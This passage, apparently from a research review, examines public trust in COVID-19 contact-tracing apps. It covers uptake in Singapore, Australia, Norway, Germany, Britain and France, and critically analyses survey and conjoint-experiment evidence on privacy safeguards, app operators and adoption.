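Speaking for the government, Balakrishnan concluded from the participation figures that Singaporeans trusted both the system and the police. Mothership (2021) reported that 350 people asked for their data to be deleted in the month after the disclosure, while more than 390,000 joined. *TraceTogether Programme Data Deregistration* (Balakrishnan, 2021) reported that by 30 April the programme had 4,923,054 participants, or about 92 per cent of people over the age of six, and only 1,155 had asked to leave. *Requests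 to deregister from TraceTogether programme* (Teo, 2022) put total requests from January 2021 to April 2022 at about 5,900.

These numbers reveal little about trust, because people had another reason to stay. Suppose that someone uses the app only if

*b* + *d* > *c*

where *b* is its value for their health, *d* is the value of being able to enter shops, schools and workplaces, and *c* is the cost to their privacy as they see it. News that the police can read the data raises *c*. If the app is voluntary, *d* is close to zero and some people will leave. If daily life depends on the app, *d* is so large that *c* can rise a great deal before anyone does. A count of departures registers only the few people for whom the balance tipped.

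The timing of the departures supports this reading. People made 350 deregistration requests in January 2021, the first month, slightly below the average of about 370 a month over the following year and more. If distrust had driven the departures, requests should have peaked that January. Either the disclosure led hardly anyone to leave, or people deregistered mostly for other reasons.

People could also withdraw without deregistering. In the week of the disclosure, RSIS's *Some TraceTogether Users Upset with Govt’s Revelation on Police Access to Data* (2021) summarised press reports of users limiting their use of the app or token. Singh had heard of people who opened the app to enter a building and switched Bluetooth off once inside. They still counted as participants but contributed nothing to contact tracing. Singh asked the government whether it could tell how many people did this, and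 noted that some might only be saving their battery.

Still, any hidden loss of trust may have been small. The full check-in rule was not yet in force in January, so leaving was easier then than it would be after May. The hospital survey covered willingness as well as use and found no drop. The broken promise may have annoyed most people without changing their view of the system.

A second study from the same hospital, *Public Perception of the Use of Digital Contact-Tracing Tools* (Huang, Tay and colleagues, 2022), asked 4,097 people to name, in their own words, their main concerns about contact-tracing technology. Software scored each word in the answers between −1 (negative) and 1 (positive) and added up the scores. The average total became more negative after the October announcement, even as uptake rose, and was at its lowest in January 2021. The researchers concluded that some of the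 uptake was involuntary. The pattern was clearest among women over 50, whose uptake climbed steeply from 24 per cent in early July while their scores declined.

Between July and October 2020, about three-quarters of the phrases about data security in people's answers concerned the collection or tracking of location, though TraceTogether did neither. By February 2021 that share had fallen to 6 per cent, and in the first two months of 2021 about one phrase in six referred to the Criminal Procedure Code. But mentions of the data being secure had also become more common. Publicity about the police power, the apology and the law may have alarmed some people and reassured others.

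Sentiment scores are a crude measure of trust. One respondent's complaint about a technical glitch scored −1.5, while another's about a privacy violation scored only −0.5, because the software scored word choice. Since the question asked for concerns, nearly every answer was bound to be negative. Battery drain was the most common complaint. Willingness also shifted easily, rising from 77 to 90 per cent after the interviewer spent two minutes explaining what such tools were for. Some of the people who changed their answers may just have been agreeing with the hospital's interviewer.

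Existing trust probably affected how people reacted to the news. In interviews for *The Roles of Trust in Government and Sense of Community*, a 50-year-old woman who had doubts about location tracking said she downloaded the app because she trusted the government. A 24-year-old woman who distrusted the government saw no benefit in the app and mentioned the backlash of early 2021.

### Australia's test of legal safeguards

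Australia took the opposite approach from Singapore, with a voluntary app and a strict law. It released COVIDSafe on 26 April 2020 under a temporary order from the health minister, and Parliament passed a permanent law, the COVIDSafe Act, on 14 May. *Australia's COVIDSafe Experiment, Phase III* (Greenleaf and Kemp, 2020) describes the Act as an attempt to build enough public confidence that a useful number of people would download the app.

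The Act made it illegal to require anyone to use the app as a condition of employment, access to services, or buying or selling goods. It restricted the transfer, storage, use and disposal of the data, and breaches could bring up to five years in prison. Only state and territory health authorities could use the data for tracing. Unlike Singapore's law, the Act had no exception for investigating serious crimes.

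If the Act reassured many people, downloads might have picked up after it passed. The table combines figures from three sources: Greenleaf and Kemp; *COVID-19 apps in Singapore and Australia*; and *Should Digital Contact Tracing Technologies be used to Control COVID-19* (Degeling, Hall and colleagues, 2021).

| Date in 2020 | Total downloads or registrations |
|---|---|
| First day (26–27 April) | About 2 million |
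| Early May | 5 million |
| Mid-May, when the Act passed | Over 5.5 million |
| 1 June | 6.13 million |
| Late September | Over 7 million |

Australians downloaded the app about 300,000 times a day in the 18 days before the Act and about 35,000 in the 18 days after it. Nearly four-fifths of all downloads up to September came before Parliament passed the Act.

This does not show that the Act failed. Downloads nearly always slow after a launch because the keenest people install an app first, and Australia's infections were also low by mid-May. More importantly, the temporary order had imposed many of the same restrictions from the first day, and the government had announced that legislation would follow, so the Act mostly made existing protections firmer. We can't tell from the download figures whether those protections contributed to the app's fast start, because Australia never offered the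 app without them.

Four days after the app's launch, Greenleaf and Kemp concluded in *Australia's 'COVIDSafe App'* (2020) that the conditions for justified public trust were lacking, and they listed nine kinds of improvement that the Act should make to the order. Nearly 3 million people had downloaded the app by then, though probably few of them had weighed the legal details. In a follow-up article, Greenleaf and Kemp still found significant deficiencies in the Act itself.

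Any law could also have only a limited effect on downloads. *Concerns and Misconceptions About the Australian Government's COVIDSafe App* reported a survey of 1,500 Australians in which 37 per cent had downloaded the app. Another 165 people, or 11 per cent, were refusing or undecided mainly because of privacy. If the law had persuaded all of them, downloads would have reached about 48 per cent. Almost as many people gave technical reasons, such as an old phone, which no legal protection could fix.

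Degeling and colleagues' study better shows what people thought of the law once they understood it. In mid-2020 they ran six online workshops with 43 residents of New South Wales. Participants read a booklet and heard short expert talks on contact tracing, the app and its legislation, and the risks of surveillance. They then questioned the experts and spent most of the remaining time debating. In the final vote, 31 people judged the protections appropriate, nine said they did not go far enough, and three said they went too far.

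The nine who wanted more protection doubted the government's ability to keep data secure and its competence in the pandemic generally. So a legal safeguard was least reassuring to people who distrusted the body responsible for it. The three who wanted less thought preventing another lockdown was worth a small loss of privacy. When the researchers asked about a sustained rise in infections, support for the existing protections fell only slightly, to 27, while the number wanting more protection rose to ten and the number wanting less rose to six. Some of the ten feared that a worsening epidemic would tempt the government to make the app compulsory.

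All but one of the groups voted against requiring people to use the app to access public or private services, even if the epidemic worsened. They thought a requirement would be unfair to people without a suitable phone. Most still wanted non-users to leave their contact details at the door, so they did not object to all compulsory record-keeping.

The vote does not estimate national opinion, because only 43 people took part and half of them were recruited from an earlier study of disease surveillance. It also measured support for a set of rules, not adoption of the app. Australians in the workshops largely approved of the protections, but adoption stalled at 28 per cent of the population. Singapore broke its promise about data, and its scheme reached 92 per cent of people over six. Comparing the two schemes by adoption alone would suggest that breaking such promises does no harm.

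### Norway's suspended app

Norway's first contact-tracing app, Smittestopp, came out in April 2020 and sent Bluetooth contacts and GPS location data to a central server. The Norwegian Institute of Public Health wanted the data both for contact tracing and for studying people's movements, and users could not agree to one purpose without the other. In June the country's data-protection authority warned the institute that it intended to ban the processing, because the intrusion was disproportionate when infections were low and few people used the app. The institute suspended the app and deleted the data. About 600,000 people, or 11 per cent of the population, had been actively using it.

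A decentralised replacement without location data followed on 21 December 2020. Both the privacy design and the permitted purposes had improved, but six months had passed without an app, everyone had to install the new one, and infections were far higher than in June. Uptake of the replacement therefore cannot show how much Norwegians valued the better design. The Norwegian case is more informative about enforcement. An independent regulator could compel a change, and did so before the public had shown much sign of abandoning the app, whereas in Singapore ministers both made the promise about data use and decided what to do when it turned out to be wrong.

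### German and British switches to a decentralised design

Germany changed the design of its contact-tracing app before anyone had used it, so only resistance to the app can be compared before and after the change. In April 2020 about 300 researchers from many countries signed an open letter warning that centralised apps could become tools of surveillance. The government dropped its centralised plan on 26 April. When the decentralised app came out on 16 June, privacy campaigners were much milder in their criticism, and people downloaded it more than 6 million times in about a day. By late 2020 downloads had reached 29 per cent of the population.

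The change of design very likely reduced organised opposition, since the critics had asked for it. Its effect on ordinary users is harder to judge because Germans never had the chance to accept or reject the original design. The developers also published the app's source code and the government advertised the app heavily, either of which could have increased acceptance. Apple's restrictions would also have made a centralised version work badly on iPhones, so users could have preferred the new design for that reason alone.

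Britain tried its centralised app on the public only on the Isle of Wight, starting in early May 2020. The app was downloaded more than 50,000 times during the trial. The island has about 140,000 people, but some of the downloads may have come from elsewhere. The government abandoned the app on 18 June after tests showed that it detected only a small fraction of nearby iPhones. The decentralised app for England and Wales came out on 24 September and had about 10 million downloads within days. By December, downloads equalled 31 per cent of the United Kingdom's population.

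If the islanders' downloads are taken at face value, the centralised app did about as well on the island as its replacement did nationally, which is weak evidence that most people did not mind the centralised design. But the trial had intensive local publicity, and islanders may have felt some pride in going first. Uptake of the national app may also have been higher because infections were rising again when it came out, and because users could order tests and check in at pubs and restaurants, which by then had to display its codes.

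In discussions held in May and June, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Confidence in a crisis* (2020) asked 28 members of the British public what would give them confidence in such an app. It identified four conditions: open evidence that the technology works, independent review, clear limits on how the data could be used, and attention to vulnerable groups. A decentralised design might help with limiting data use, but it was not itself a condition.

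### France's relaunch with the same design

France is a useful contrast to Germany and Britain because it kept its centralised design and changed almost everything else. The first app, StopCovid, came out on 2 June 2020, and by October fewer than 4 per cent of the population had downloaded it. On 22 October the government relaunched it as TousAntiCovid ("everyone against COVID"), adding infection figures and information about where to get tested. Downloads reached about 17 per cent of the population by late 2020.

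Uptake more than quadrupled within months even though the app's design was centralised. This is evidence against the strongest privacy argument, that people will refuse centralised apps whatever else they offer. A decentralised app might still have had higher uptake, as Germany's did.

The cause of the rise is less clear. The government changed the app's name and functions at the same time and promoted it much more. A second national lockdown began eight days after the relaunch, when infections were much higher than in June. The government then added a function for producing the certificate that people had to carry whenever they left home. People could download the app for the certificate and leave Bluetooth tracing switched off.

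## Surveys of who accepted tracing apps and why

France's download counts show how many people got the relaunched app, but not who they were or what they thought of it. Surveys covered both, although many were about apps that did not exist yet.

One of the largest surveys, *Acceptability of App-Based Contact Tracing for COVID-19*, covered 5,995 people in France, Germany, Italy, Britain and the United States in March and April 2020. The researchers described an app, checked that people had understood the description and asked whether they would install it. 74.8 per cent said they probably or definitely would. When asked about an app that phone companies would install automatically but users could delete at any time, 67.7 per cent said they would keep it. These answers, which the researchers call "support", are people's predictions of what they would do. Automatic installation might still have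 produced more users, since people who put off installing an app may also put off deleting one.

People who completely trusted their national government were 25.9 percentage points more likely to say they would install the app than people with no trust in it (95 per cent interval 21.6 to 30.3), with age, country, health and other recorded characteristics held equal. Italians, the most willing, were 15.1 points more likely to say yes than Americans, the least willing. Carrying a phone was a stronger predictor than trust or country, with people who always carried theirs 33.6 points more likely to say yes than people who rarely did. Trust was even more closely related to keeping an automatically installed app, and the researchers concluded that automatic installation might be an option only for governments with fairly high public trust.

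Forty-two per cent of respondents chose fear of government surveillance after the epidemic as a reason against installing the app, and 35 per cent chose fear that it would expose their phone to hackers. People who distrusted their government were more likely to mention surveillance. Respondents who would install the app gave about as many reasons against it as those who would not, but they gave far more reasons in favour, such as protecting family and friends.

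The overall level of willingness in any one survey means little. Kostka and Habich-Sobiegalla report in *Covid-19 contact tracing apps* that 41 per cent of Germans and 39 per cent of Americans accepted such apps in June 2020. In the five-country survey that spring, at least 68 per cent of respondents in each country had said they would install one. Support may have fallen between the surveys, and the questions differed. The five-country survey also excluded about 40 per cent of the people who agreed to take part, for failing a comprehension check, and a German follow-up found that people who failed were less willing to install an app. According to *COVID-19 Contact Tracing and Privacy* (2020), willingness in earlier surveys ranged from 27 to 84 per cent. Comparisons between groups within one survey are more reliable.

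### Trust in governments, health services, companies and apps

Trust in government is only one kind of institutional trust that might matter. Dowthwaite, Wagner and colleagues measured several kinds separately in a survey of 1,001 people in the United Kingdom in December 2020, three months after the NHS app came out (*The relationship between trust and attitudes towards the COVID-19 digital contact-tracing app*, 2022). They also combined eight questions into a score for trust in the app itself.

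| Organisation | Average trust (1 to 5) | Correlation with trust in the app |
|---|---|---|
| NHS | 4.11 | 0.47 |
| Small venues, such as independent pubs | 3.44 | 0.34 |
| Large venues, such as chain restaurants | 3.32 | 0.41 |
| Local council | 3.30 | 0.51 |
| Technology companies, such as Google and Apple | 3.18 | 0.50 |
| UK government | 3.01 | 0.53 |
| Private contractors, such as Serco | 2.83 | 0.49 |

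People trusted the NHS far more than the government, but trust in the app correlated about equally with trust in each. Trust in chain restaurants also correlated with trust in the app, at 0.41, though the restaurants' only role was to display its check-in codes. Much of the pattern may come from a general tendency to trust or distrust organisations. The NHS's correlation may also be a little low because so many people trusted it, which left less variation in their answers. The figures therefore cannot show whether the NHS's name attracted more users to the app than the government's name would have.

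Trust in the app was clearly related to adoption, averaging 3.89 among people who had the app, 3.24 among those who had deleted it and 2.78 among those who did not intend to download it. When Dowthwaite and colleagues asked the last group why, 40 per cent said they did not want to be tracked, 30 per cent doubted that the app would work and 27 per cent distrusted the people who built it.

Kozyreva and colleagues found something similar in Germany, where they surveyed 4,357 people in four rounds between March and November 2020, the last two after the country's app had come out. Trust in the app's security and belief in its effectiveness best predicted whether people had downloaded it. Among those who had not, belief in its effectiveness best predicted whether they intended to. Trust in science and government guidelines was moderately related to both views of the app, so trust in institutions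 may affect adoption partly by shaping what people think of the app.

Evidence on technology companies is less consistent. Kostka and Habich-Sobiegalla found that Chinese respondents distrusted these companies on privacy but were more accepting of government use of digital technology. They found that the opposite seemed true in Germany and the United States. But Kozyreva and colleagues found that Germans trusted the security of their government's app more than that of a hypothetical system from Apple and Google.

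The German survey belonged to an international project that asked matching questions in several countries. In the spring of 2020 its researchers assigned each respondent at random to read about one of three hypothetical schemes:

- a voluntary government app that stored data on a government server;
- compulsory tracking through the phone networks, with fines or arrest for people who broke lockdown;
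- a voluntary Bluetooth system from Apple and Google that did not tell the government who had been exposed.

In the Australian version, *The acceptability and uptake of smartphone tracking for COVID-19 in Australia* (Garrett, White and colleagues, 2021), people trusted Apple and Google less than the government to protect privacy and to use the data only for the pandemic. They still accepted the three schemes about equally. Some people may have disliked the companies but liked that the government would not learn who had been exposed.

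China had by far the highest acceptance of tracing apps in Kostka and Habich-Sobiegalla's comparison, at 80 per cent. In China, 78 per cent of respondents also said they trusted government institutions "a lot", compared with 20 per cent in Germany and 8 per cent in the United States. The researchers warn that self-censorship inflates the Chinese trust figure. Self-censorship could also create a false link between trust and acceptance within China, because a nervous respondent would give the safe answer to both questions. In Germany and the United States, where self-censorship is less likely, people who trusted the state were also more accepting of the apps.

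### The privacy calculus

Many of these researchers explain their results with the privacy calculus, a theory that people disclose personal information when they expect the benefits to outweigh the risks. In the notation used earlier for Singapore, someone uses a voluntary app if its value to them, *b*, exceeds the harm they expect to their privacy, *c*. Trust could lower *c*, because people expect less misuse, or raise *b*, because they expect the authorities to make the scheme work.

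*The Roles of Trust in Government and Sense of Community* tested both routes on 626 Singaporeans who already had the TraceTogether app or token. The researchers measured trust in government in January and February 2021, around the time of the police disclosure. In August they measured privacy concerns, perceived benefits and willingness to keep using the system even if it became optional. They then estimated how many standard deviations each factor changed when another rose by one standard deviation. With higher trust, privacy concerns were 0.39 lower and perceived benefits 0.28 higher. Willingness fell by only 0.07 with higher concerns but rose by 0.53 with higher perceived benefits. Multiplying along each route gives the share of the relationship between trust and willingness that runs through it:

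through privacy concerns: (−0.39) × (−0.07) ≈ 0.03

through perceived benefits: 0.28 × 0.53 ≈ 0.15

Trust was more closely related to privacy concerns than to perceived benefits, but its indirect association with willingness was about five times as strong through benefits as through concerns, because concerns barely predicted willingness. The sample probably understates the importance of privacy, since it excluded anyone worried enough to avoid the system altogether. People who felt a sense of community with other users also perceived greater benefits, especially if they had little trust in the government, but they were no less concerned about privacy.

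Perceived benefits also mattered in Taiwan, where Garrett, Wang and colleagues (2022) found that the best predictor of acceptance was people's belief that a scheme would lower their own chance of infection (*High Acceptance of COVID-19 Tracing Technologies in Taiwan*). Trust in the provider's intentions and in its protection of data also predicted acceptance. Satisfaction with the government's general performance did not predict it once the model included these more specific beliefs.

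In Britain the two fears were more evenly balanced. *Public acceptance of privacy-encroaching policies to address the COVID-19 pandemic* (Lewandowsky, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) found that fear of the virus increased acceptance by about as much as fear of harm from the scheme reduced it. Trust in the government was a much stronger predictor than either. However, the survey measured trust only by asking whether the government would collect no more data than it needed, use the data only for the pandemic and protect people's privacy, so someone could distrust ministers in general and still answer yes to all three questions.

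In Germany, the share of respondents who found it acceptable for the government to have access to people's medical records fell from 68 per cent in March 2020 to 35 per cent in November, although infections were rising steeply again. A simple trade-off between danger and privacy does not explain that drop. Support for collecting data on people's contacts fits the trade-off better, since it fell from 49 per cent in March and then recovered to 45 per cent in November. People may have learned during the year which measures they thought were appropriate, and their support in the first weeks of the emergency was a poor guide to what they would accept later.

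### Which comes first, trust or acceptance?

All these results are correlations, and trust need not be the cause. In the British survey, respondents said whether they accepted a scheme before they answered the questions about trust, so agreeing to use a government app may have led some of them to rate the government more highly. The German and British users who trusted their app may have come to trust it after months of using it without trouble.

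The Singapore study reduces this problem by measuring trust six months before it measured willingness. But it did not also measure willingness in January, so people who were already willing then may have trusted the government more for that reason. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot tell which caused the other.

Something else, such as loyalty to the governing party or a habit of following official advice, could produce both trust and acceptance. The 25.9-point difference in the five-country survey therefore does not show how much acceptance would rise if a government won people's trust. The true effect could also be larger than some estimates. Lewandowsky and colleagues held perceived harm equal when they estimated the effect of trust, but if trust works partly by making a scheme seem less harmful, that adjustment removes some of trust's effect.

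*COVID-19 Contact Tracing and Privacy* identified a further problem with comparing users and non-users, using small surveys repeated from April to November 2020. As people who are less concerned about privacy download an app, worried people make up a growing share of those without it. Suppose 40 people in a group of 100 are worried about privacy, and 10 of them download the app along with 30 of the others. The share of non-users who are worried rises from 40 to 50 per cent, even though nobody has changed their mind. A government that polled only non-users could wrongly conclude that its app was losing public confidence.

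### Sunset clauses, opt-outs and local storage

In the matched surveys, legal and technical safeguards seem to greatly increase acceptance. In Taiwan, 67 to 73 per cent of respondents accepted the three schemes as described, and 77 to 82 per cent accepted them with a sunset clause that deleted the data after six months. Storing data on users' phones raised acceptance of the government app to 83 per cent. Adding an opt-out to the compulsory scheme raised its acceptance to 88 per cent in Taiwan, 87 per cent in Australia and nearly 90 per cent in Britain.

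These increases are partly a product of how the researchers asked. In Britain, Lewandowsky and colleagues put the questions about safeguards only to people who had just rejected the scheme. They then added those who changed their minds to the people who had accepted it originally. If a share *p* accepts the original scheme and a share *q* of the refusers accepts the amended one, the reported figure is

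*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*

which can never be lower than *p*. A fair figure would also subtract the share *r* of the original accepters who dislike the amended scheme:

*p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*q*

For example, if 70 per cent accept a scheme and a third of the refusers change their minds when a safeguard is added, reported acceptance is 80 per cent. If one in ten of the original accepters would now refuse, the true figure is 73 per cent. If one in seven would, it is 70 per cent, the same as without the safeguard.

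Inconsistent answers add to the bias. If one person in ten changed their answer at random each time, researchers using the follow-up question would count three points of new acceptance among the refusers but miss seven points of new refusal among everyone else. Acceptance in Britain did fall slightly when the researchers asked everyone about the same unamended scheme a second time.

The Australian, German and Taiwanese surveys had the same flaw, so their agreement does not make the result more reliable. The Taiwanese figures allow a rough check on the size of the flaw's effect. Only 67 per cent of respondents accepted the government app presented as voluntary from the start, yet 88 per cent supposedly accepted the compulsory scheme with an opt-out, which made it nearly voluntary. Likewise, the Apple and Google system, which already stored data on the phone, had 73 per cent acceptance, ten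 points less than the government app with local storage added. The schemes differed in other ways, but it is hard to see why those differences would make the amended versions so much more popular.

The bias probably matters least for sunset clauses, because few people who accept a scheme would object to deleting its data after six months. It matters more for opt-outs. Someone might accept compulsory tracking because it covers people who break quarantine, and stop supporting it if those people could opt out.

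Lewandowsky and colleagues advised governments to include and publicise a clear sunset clause because, they argued, people care how long data is kept but are relatively unconcerned about where. The evidence shows only that some people who refused the apps, including roughly a third of refusers in Taiwan, said that deletion after six months would change their minds.

### From stated acceptance to use

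Australia is the usual example of the intention-behaviour gap because Garrett and colleagues surveyed people before and after COVIDSafe came out. The last two rows of the table show the share who had downloaded the app multiplied by the researchers' estimates of how many users had it working.

| Measure | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Accepted one of the hypothetical schemes (April 2020) | 62–70% |
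| Had downloaded COVIDSafe or intended to (May–June) | 58% |
| Had downloaded it | 44% |
| Had it registered, with Bluetooth on in public | About 38% |
| Had it working, allowing for a fault on iPhones before 19 June | About 27% |

The gap between acceptance and downloads is 18 to 26 points, but only part of it comes from people not doing what they said they would. Some of it is a gap between support and adoption, because the researchers asked whether the use of tracking data was acceptable under the compulsory scheme, but whether people would use the two voluntary schemes. They also surveyed different people in April than in May and June, so they did not observe anyone going back on a stated intention.

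Another 14 points come from people who said they still intended to download COVIDSafe. Many of them were weighing the pros and cons, and by June others were waiting to see what everyone else did or had not thought about it yet. Most users had downloaded the app within a week of its launch, so many of the people who were still undecided probably never downloaded it.

Privacy concerns do not explain the gap well. Respondents saw COVIDSafe as less risky than the hypothetical government app and thought it gave them more control over their data, perhaps partly because of the COVIDSafe Act. But they thought it was less useful, and had become less worried about the virus as infections fell. Garrett and colleagues concluded that many people who approved of tracking in principle no longer thought it necessary. In the privacy calculus, *b* had fallen more than *c*.

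Falling infections cannot fully explain the gap, because Germany had a similar one when infections were rising. About 60 per cent of Germans said in spring 2020 that they would use one of the two voluntary schemes. Only 41 per cent had downloaded the real app by November, and people were more pessimistic about its effectiveness than they had been about that of the hypothetical ones. Adopting an app also takes more effort than agreeing to use one in a survey, where respondents are told about the app and its benefits. In real life, people have to hear about it, find it and install it.

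In the Australian survey, people were more willing to impose an app on others than to accept one themselves. In June 2020, 67 per cent agreed that everyone arriving in Australia should have to use COVIDSafe, but only 54 per cent were willing to download another country's app if entry required it.

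## Experiments that varied app design, safeguards and messages

The matched surveys exaggerated the appeal of safeguards because they offered safeguards only to people who had already refused an app. Experiments avoid this by randomly assigning people to see different versions of an app and comparing their answers. Most experiments on contact-tracing apps measured intended adoption, meaning whether people said they would install a hypothetical app, but two tried to change what people did.

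### How a conjoint experiment isolates one feature

Suppose 400 people each read about one app and say how likely they are to install it, from 0 to 100. The researcher lets chance decide where the app stores its data and who runs it, so about 100 people see each combination. Their average answers might look like this:

| | Data on the phone | Data on a server | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run by a health service | 52 | 48 | 50 |
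| Run by a technology company | 46 | 40 | 43 |
| Average | 49 | 44 | |

The effect of phone storage is the difference between the column averages, 49 − 44 = 5 points. Personality and the operator can't explain this difference, because the people who read about phone storage are on average no more anxious or trusting than the others, and half of each group read about a health service.

Suppose that in the real world health services always use servers and technology companies always use phones. An observer would see only the 48 for server storage and the 46 for phone storage, and would conclude that phone storage makes an app slightly less popular. Comparisons between countries have this problem.

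In the example, phone storage adds four points to the health service's app and six to the company's, so the five-point average depends on which operators the researcher included. Some conjoint experiments instead show two apps side by side and ask which one people would install. Because people must pick one, the average app is chosen half the time, and a popular version may still be one that most people would never install.

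### Storage in an American experiment

Zhang and colleagues varied six features of an imaginary American app in June 2020. The 1,883 smartphone owners who answered put their chance of downloading it at 47 out of 100 on average. Decentralised storage raised their answers by 5.4 points compared with centralised storage. If everyone who answered 60 or more counts as a likely user, 44 per cent would have downloaded the decentralised version and 39 per cent the centralised one.

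None of the other five features had a statistically significant effect:

- the developer (Apple and Google, the national Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the state government, or university researchers);
- the name ("contact tracing" or "exposure notification");
- the expiry rule (when the national agency declared the pandemic over, when a vaccine arrived, or no date given);
- the share of smartphone owners who would have to use it (60 or 80 per cent);
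- the technology (satellite location tracking, Bluetooth, or Bluetooth with a diagram).

Small effects could still have gone undetected. If answers were spread evenly over the scale, the margin of error would be about ±2.6 points for the effect of the name and ±3.7 points for a comparison of two developers. So Apple and Google's new name probably did not change Americans' willingness by much, but it could have added a point or two. By the same calculation, the effect of storage is about four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

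An earlier round of the same research also gave the storage result some support. *Apps Against the Spread*, by Utz, Becker and colleagues, reports that this round surveyed 2,612 Americans around the start of April 2020 and found advantages for decentralised storage and for using Bluetooth rather than location tracking.

Still, many respondents did not understand the app they were judging. On average, they answered only 3.2 of five true-or-false questions correctly, even though they could look back at the article. Almost a third thought the app would send them the names of infected people, though every version of the article said it would not identify anyone by name. The diagram did not help them understand the app. These respondents were probably reacting more to what the article told them about the difference between a phone and a server than to the technical difference itself.

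### Why British respondents preferred a centralised app

Britons, by contrast, seemed to prefer a centralised app to a decentralised one if the NHS ran it. Horvath, Banducci and James (2020), in *Citizens’ Attitudes to Contact Tracing Apps*, surveyed 1,504 people in May 2020, when the only official British app was the centralised one on trial on the Isle of Wight. Each respondent saw five pairs of apps and chose which app in each pair they would install. They chose a centralised app run by the NHS in 55.9 per cent of the pairs where it appeared, a decentralised app in 47.6 per cent, and a centralised app run by the government in 45.9 per cent.

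The American article strongly favoured the decentralised version, describing its data as "better protected" and data in the centralised version as "less protected". It also said that decentralisation would make health authorities less able to manage and analyse the data. The 5.4 points therefore measure how Americans weighed those two statements.

The British experiment did not vary storage separately from the operator. Its three options were an NHS server, a government server and a decentralised system, so respondents could not choose a decentralised app run by the NHS, which is what England and Wales eventually got. The decentralised app was always paired with a centralised one and was chosen 47.6 per cent of the time, close to an even split. The gap between the NHS and government servers, both centralised, was 10 points. British respondents cared a good deal about who held the data and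 only slightly, if at all, about whether it was held centrally.

People who trusted the NHS highly were keener on its app and gave up more privacy within centralised systems. But people with little trust in the NHS did not clearly favour the decentralised app, even though decentralisation is supposed to appeal to them in particular.

Horvath and colleagues also gave a random group of respondents a short text about data breaches becoming more common. The text made no difference to their choice between the three systems. There was some evidence that, among centralised apps, it strengthened their preference for those that deleted the data once vaccines or tests were available over those that kept it indefinitely.

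A small American study shows that a description can reverse the result on storage. *Decentralized is not risk-free* (2020) reports a survey with 208 valid responses from online workers in April and May 2020. Respondents were told that a decentralised app might let technically skilled users work out who had infected them, and that a centralised app would let health workers and authorities know users' identities. Most preferred the centralised design, but the survey ruled out hacking of the central server, one of that design's main risks.

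Li, Cobb and colleagues (2020), in *What Makes People Install a COVID-19 Contact-Tracing App?*, gave a more neutral description to 1,963 Americans in November 2020. They said where the app matched contacts and what health authorities would learn, but not which design protected data better. The share who at least somewhat agreed that they would install the app was 58.4 per cent for a decentralised design, 60.1 per cent for a centralised one with anonymous identifiers, and 58.4 per cent for a centralised one with real identities, with no significant differences. This is the best test of storage in these experiments, and it suggests that the design has little effect on intended adoption unless someone tells people why it matters.

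### The operator and the practical benefits

The NHS's advantage also appeared in a larger British study. Wiertz, Banerjee and colleagues (2020), in *Predicted Adoption Rates of Contact Tracing App Configurations*, asked 2,061 people in April 2020 to choose between apps that varied in up to ten ways, or to install none. Respondents preferred the NHS to be in charge, also liked an independent body, and were put off if the government or a private technology firm ran the app. The other feature that mattered most was priority testing for users who had to isolate.

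From each person's choices the researchers estimated how many people would adopt four versions of the app.

| Simulated app | Predicted adoption |
|---|---|
| The app the government seemed to be planning | 51.1% |
| "Big Brother" app that ignored privacy and civil liberties but gave access to testing | 54.6% |
| Recommended app: NHS oversight, priority testing, 14-day storage, no location upload, no monitoring of isolation | 73.5% |
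| Most popular combination, whatever its effect on privacy | 77.6% |

Privacy protections lowered support for the recommended app by only four points, and support was still 22 points higher than for the expected app, mainly because of the NHS and the tests. Respondents preferred some less private features. They wanted the app to upload their location, perhaps because they thought tracing needed it, and to keep their data until the pandemic ended instead of deleting it after 14 days. They disliked storage for "as long as necessary", so a definite end seems to have mattered more than a short period.

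Wiertz and colleagues warned that real adoption would be lower than predicted because they had told every respondent about the app. The real app carried the NHS name and let people order tests, but by December 2020 its downloads equalled 31 per cent of the United Kingdom's population, well below the prediction for even the least popular version. The percentages are therefore poor forecasts, though the ranking of the four apps may be sound.

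Neither the June nor the November experiment found a significant difference in Americans' acceptance of apps from different developers. The November options were state health authorities, federal health authorities, a large technology company, and the respondent's employer or school. Opposite preferences may have partly cancelled out. People in rural areas were much less willing to install a technology company's app than a state health authority's, while people in cities were about equally willing to install either. Changing the operator can raise acceptance if the public trusts one body far more than the alternatives, as Britons trusted the NHS, but Americans had no such body.

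### Perceived risk, benefits and other people's adoption

The November experiment also helps test the privacy calculus, because Li and colleagues raised people's sense of risk and then checked whether their intentions changed. They combined three storage designs, three uses of location, four developers and four security statements into 144 descriptions. One security statement mentioned no risk, and the other three each warned of a specific risk. Each respondent read one description and had to pass a quiz on it.

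| Warning | Agreed that the app was a risk to their security and privacy | Would install it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.3% | 60.1% |
| Hackers might steal the data | 62.8% | 59.4% |
| The data might be kept too long and used for other purposes | 59.7% | 55.3% |
| Contacts might guess who was infected | 53.6% | 60.0% |

The warning about hackers made nearly 20 per cent more of the sample see a risk, but intended adoption hardly changed. This suggests more strongly than the survey correlations do that a general sense of risk has little effect. Only the warning about other uses (function creep) significantly reduced people's willingness to install the app. The evidence for that effect is weak, because it only just reached significance and the study compared ten design conditions with their baselines. If none of the ten had any effect and the tests were independent, there would still be about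 a 40 per cent chance of at least one significant result.

Collecting more data could make the app more attractive. When infected users' locations went to a server so that health workers could find infection hotspots, 61.1 per cent of respondents would install the app, compared with 57.1 per cent when it collected no location data. The description mentioned the benefit alongside the data collection, so respondents were judging the two together.

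Together, the four design choices accounted for about 0.4 per cent of the variation in intentions to install the app, while personal characteristics, such as age, fear of the virus and concern for others, accounted for about 32 per cent. Among the beliefs linking all these factors to intentions, perceived benefits usually mattered more than perceived privacy risk, and the belief that other people would install the app often mattered more still. Although 59 per cent of participants said they would install it, only 42 per cent thought most people in their area would. A government could therefore gain users by publishing accurate figures on how many people are willing to install the app.

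This last part of the analysis is weaker than the rest. The researchers assigned the descriptions at random, but not the beliefs about benefits and other people. Respondents also stated their intentions first, as in the British survey of trust, so some may have adjusted their later answers to match.

### Police access and time limits in three countries

Utz and colleagues tested the effect of who receives the data, which the American experiments had mostly left out. Between June and August 2020, they surveyed about 1,000 people in each of Germany, the United States and China. In this vignette experiment, each participant rated short descriptions of ten imaginary apps, assembled from randomly chosen parts. Two apps served each of five purposes, including contact tracing and enforcing quarantine.

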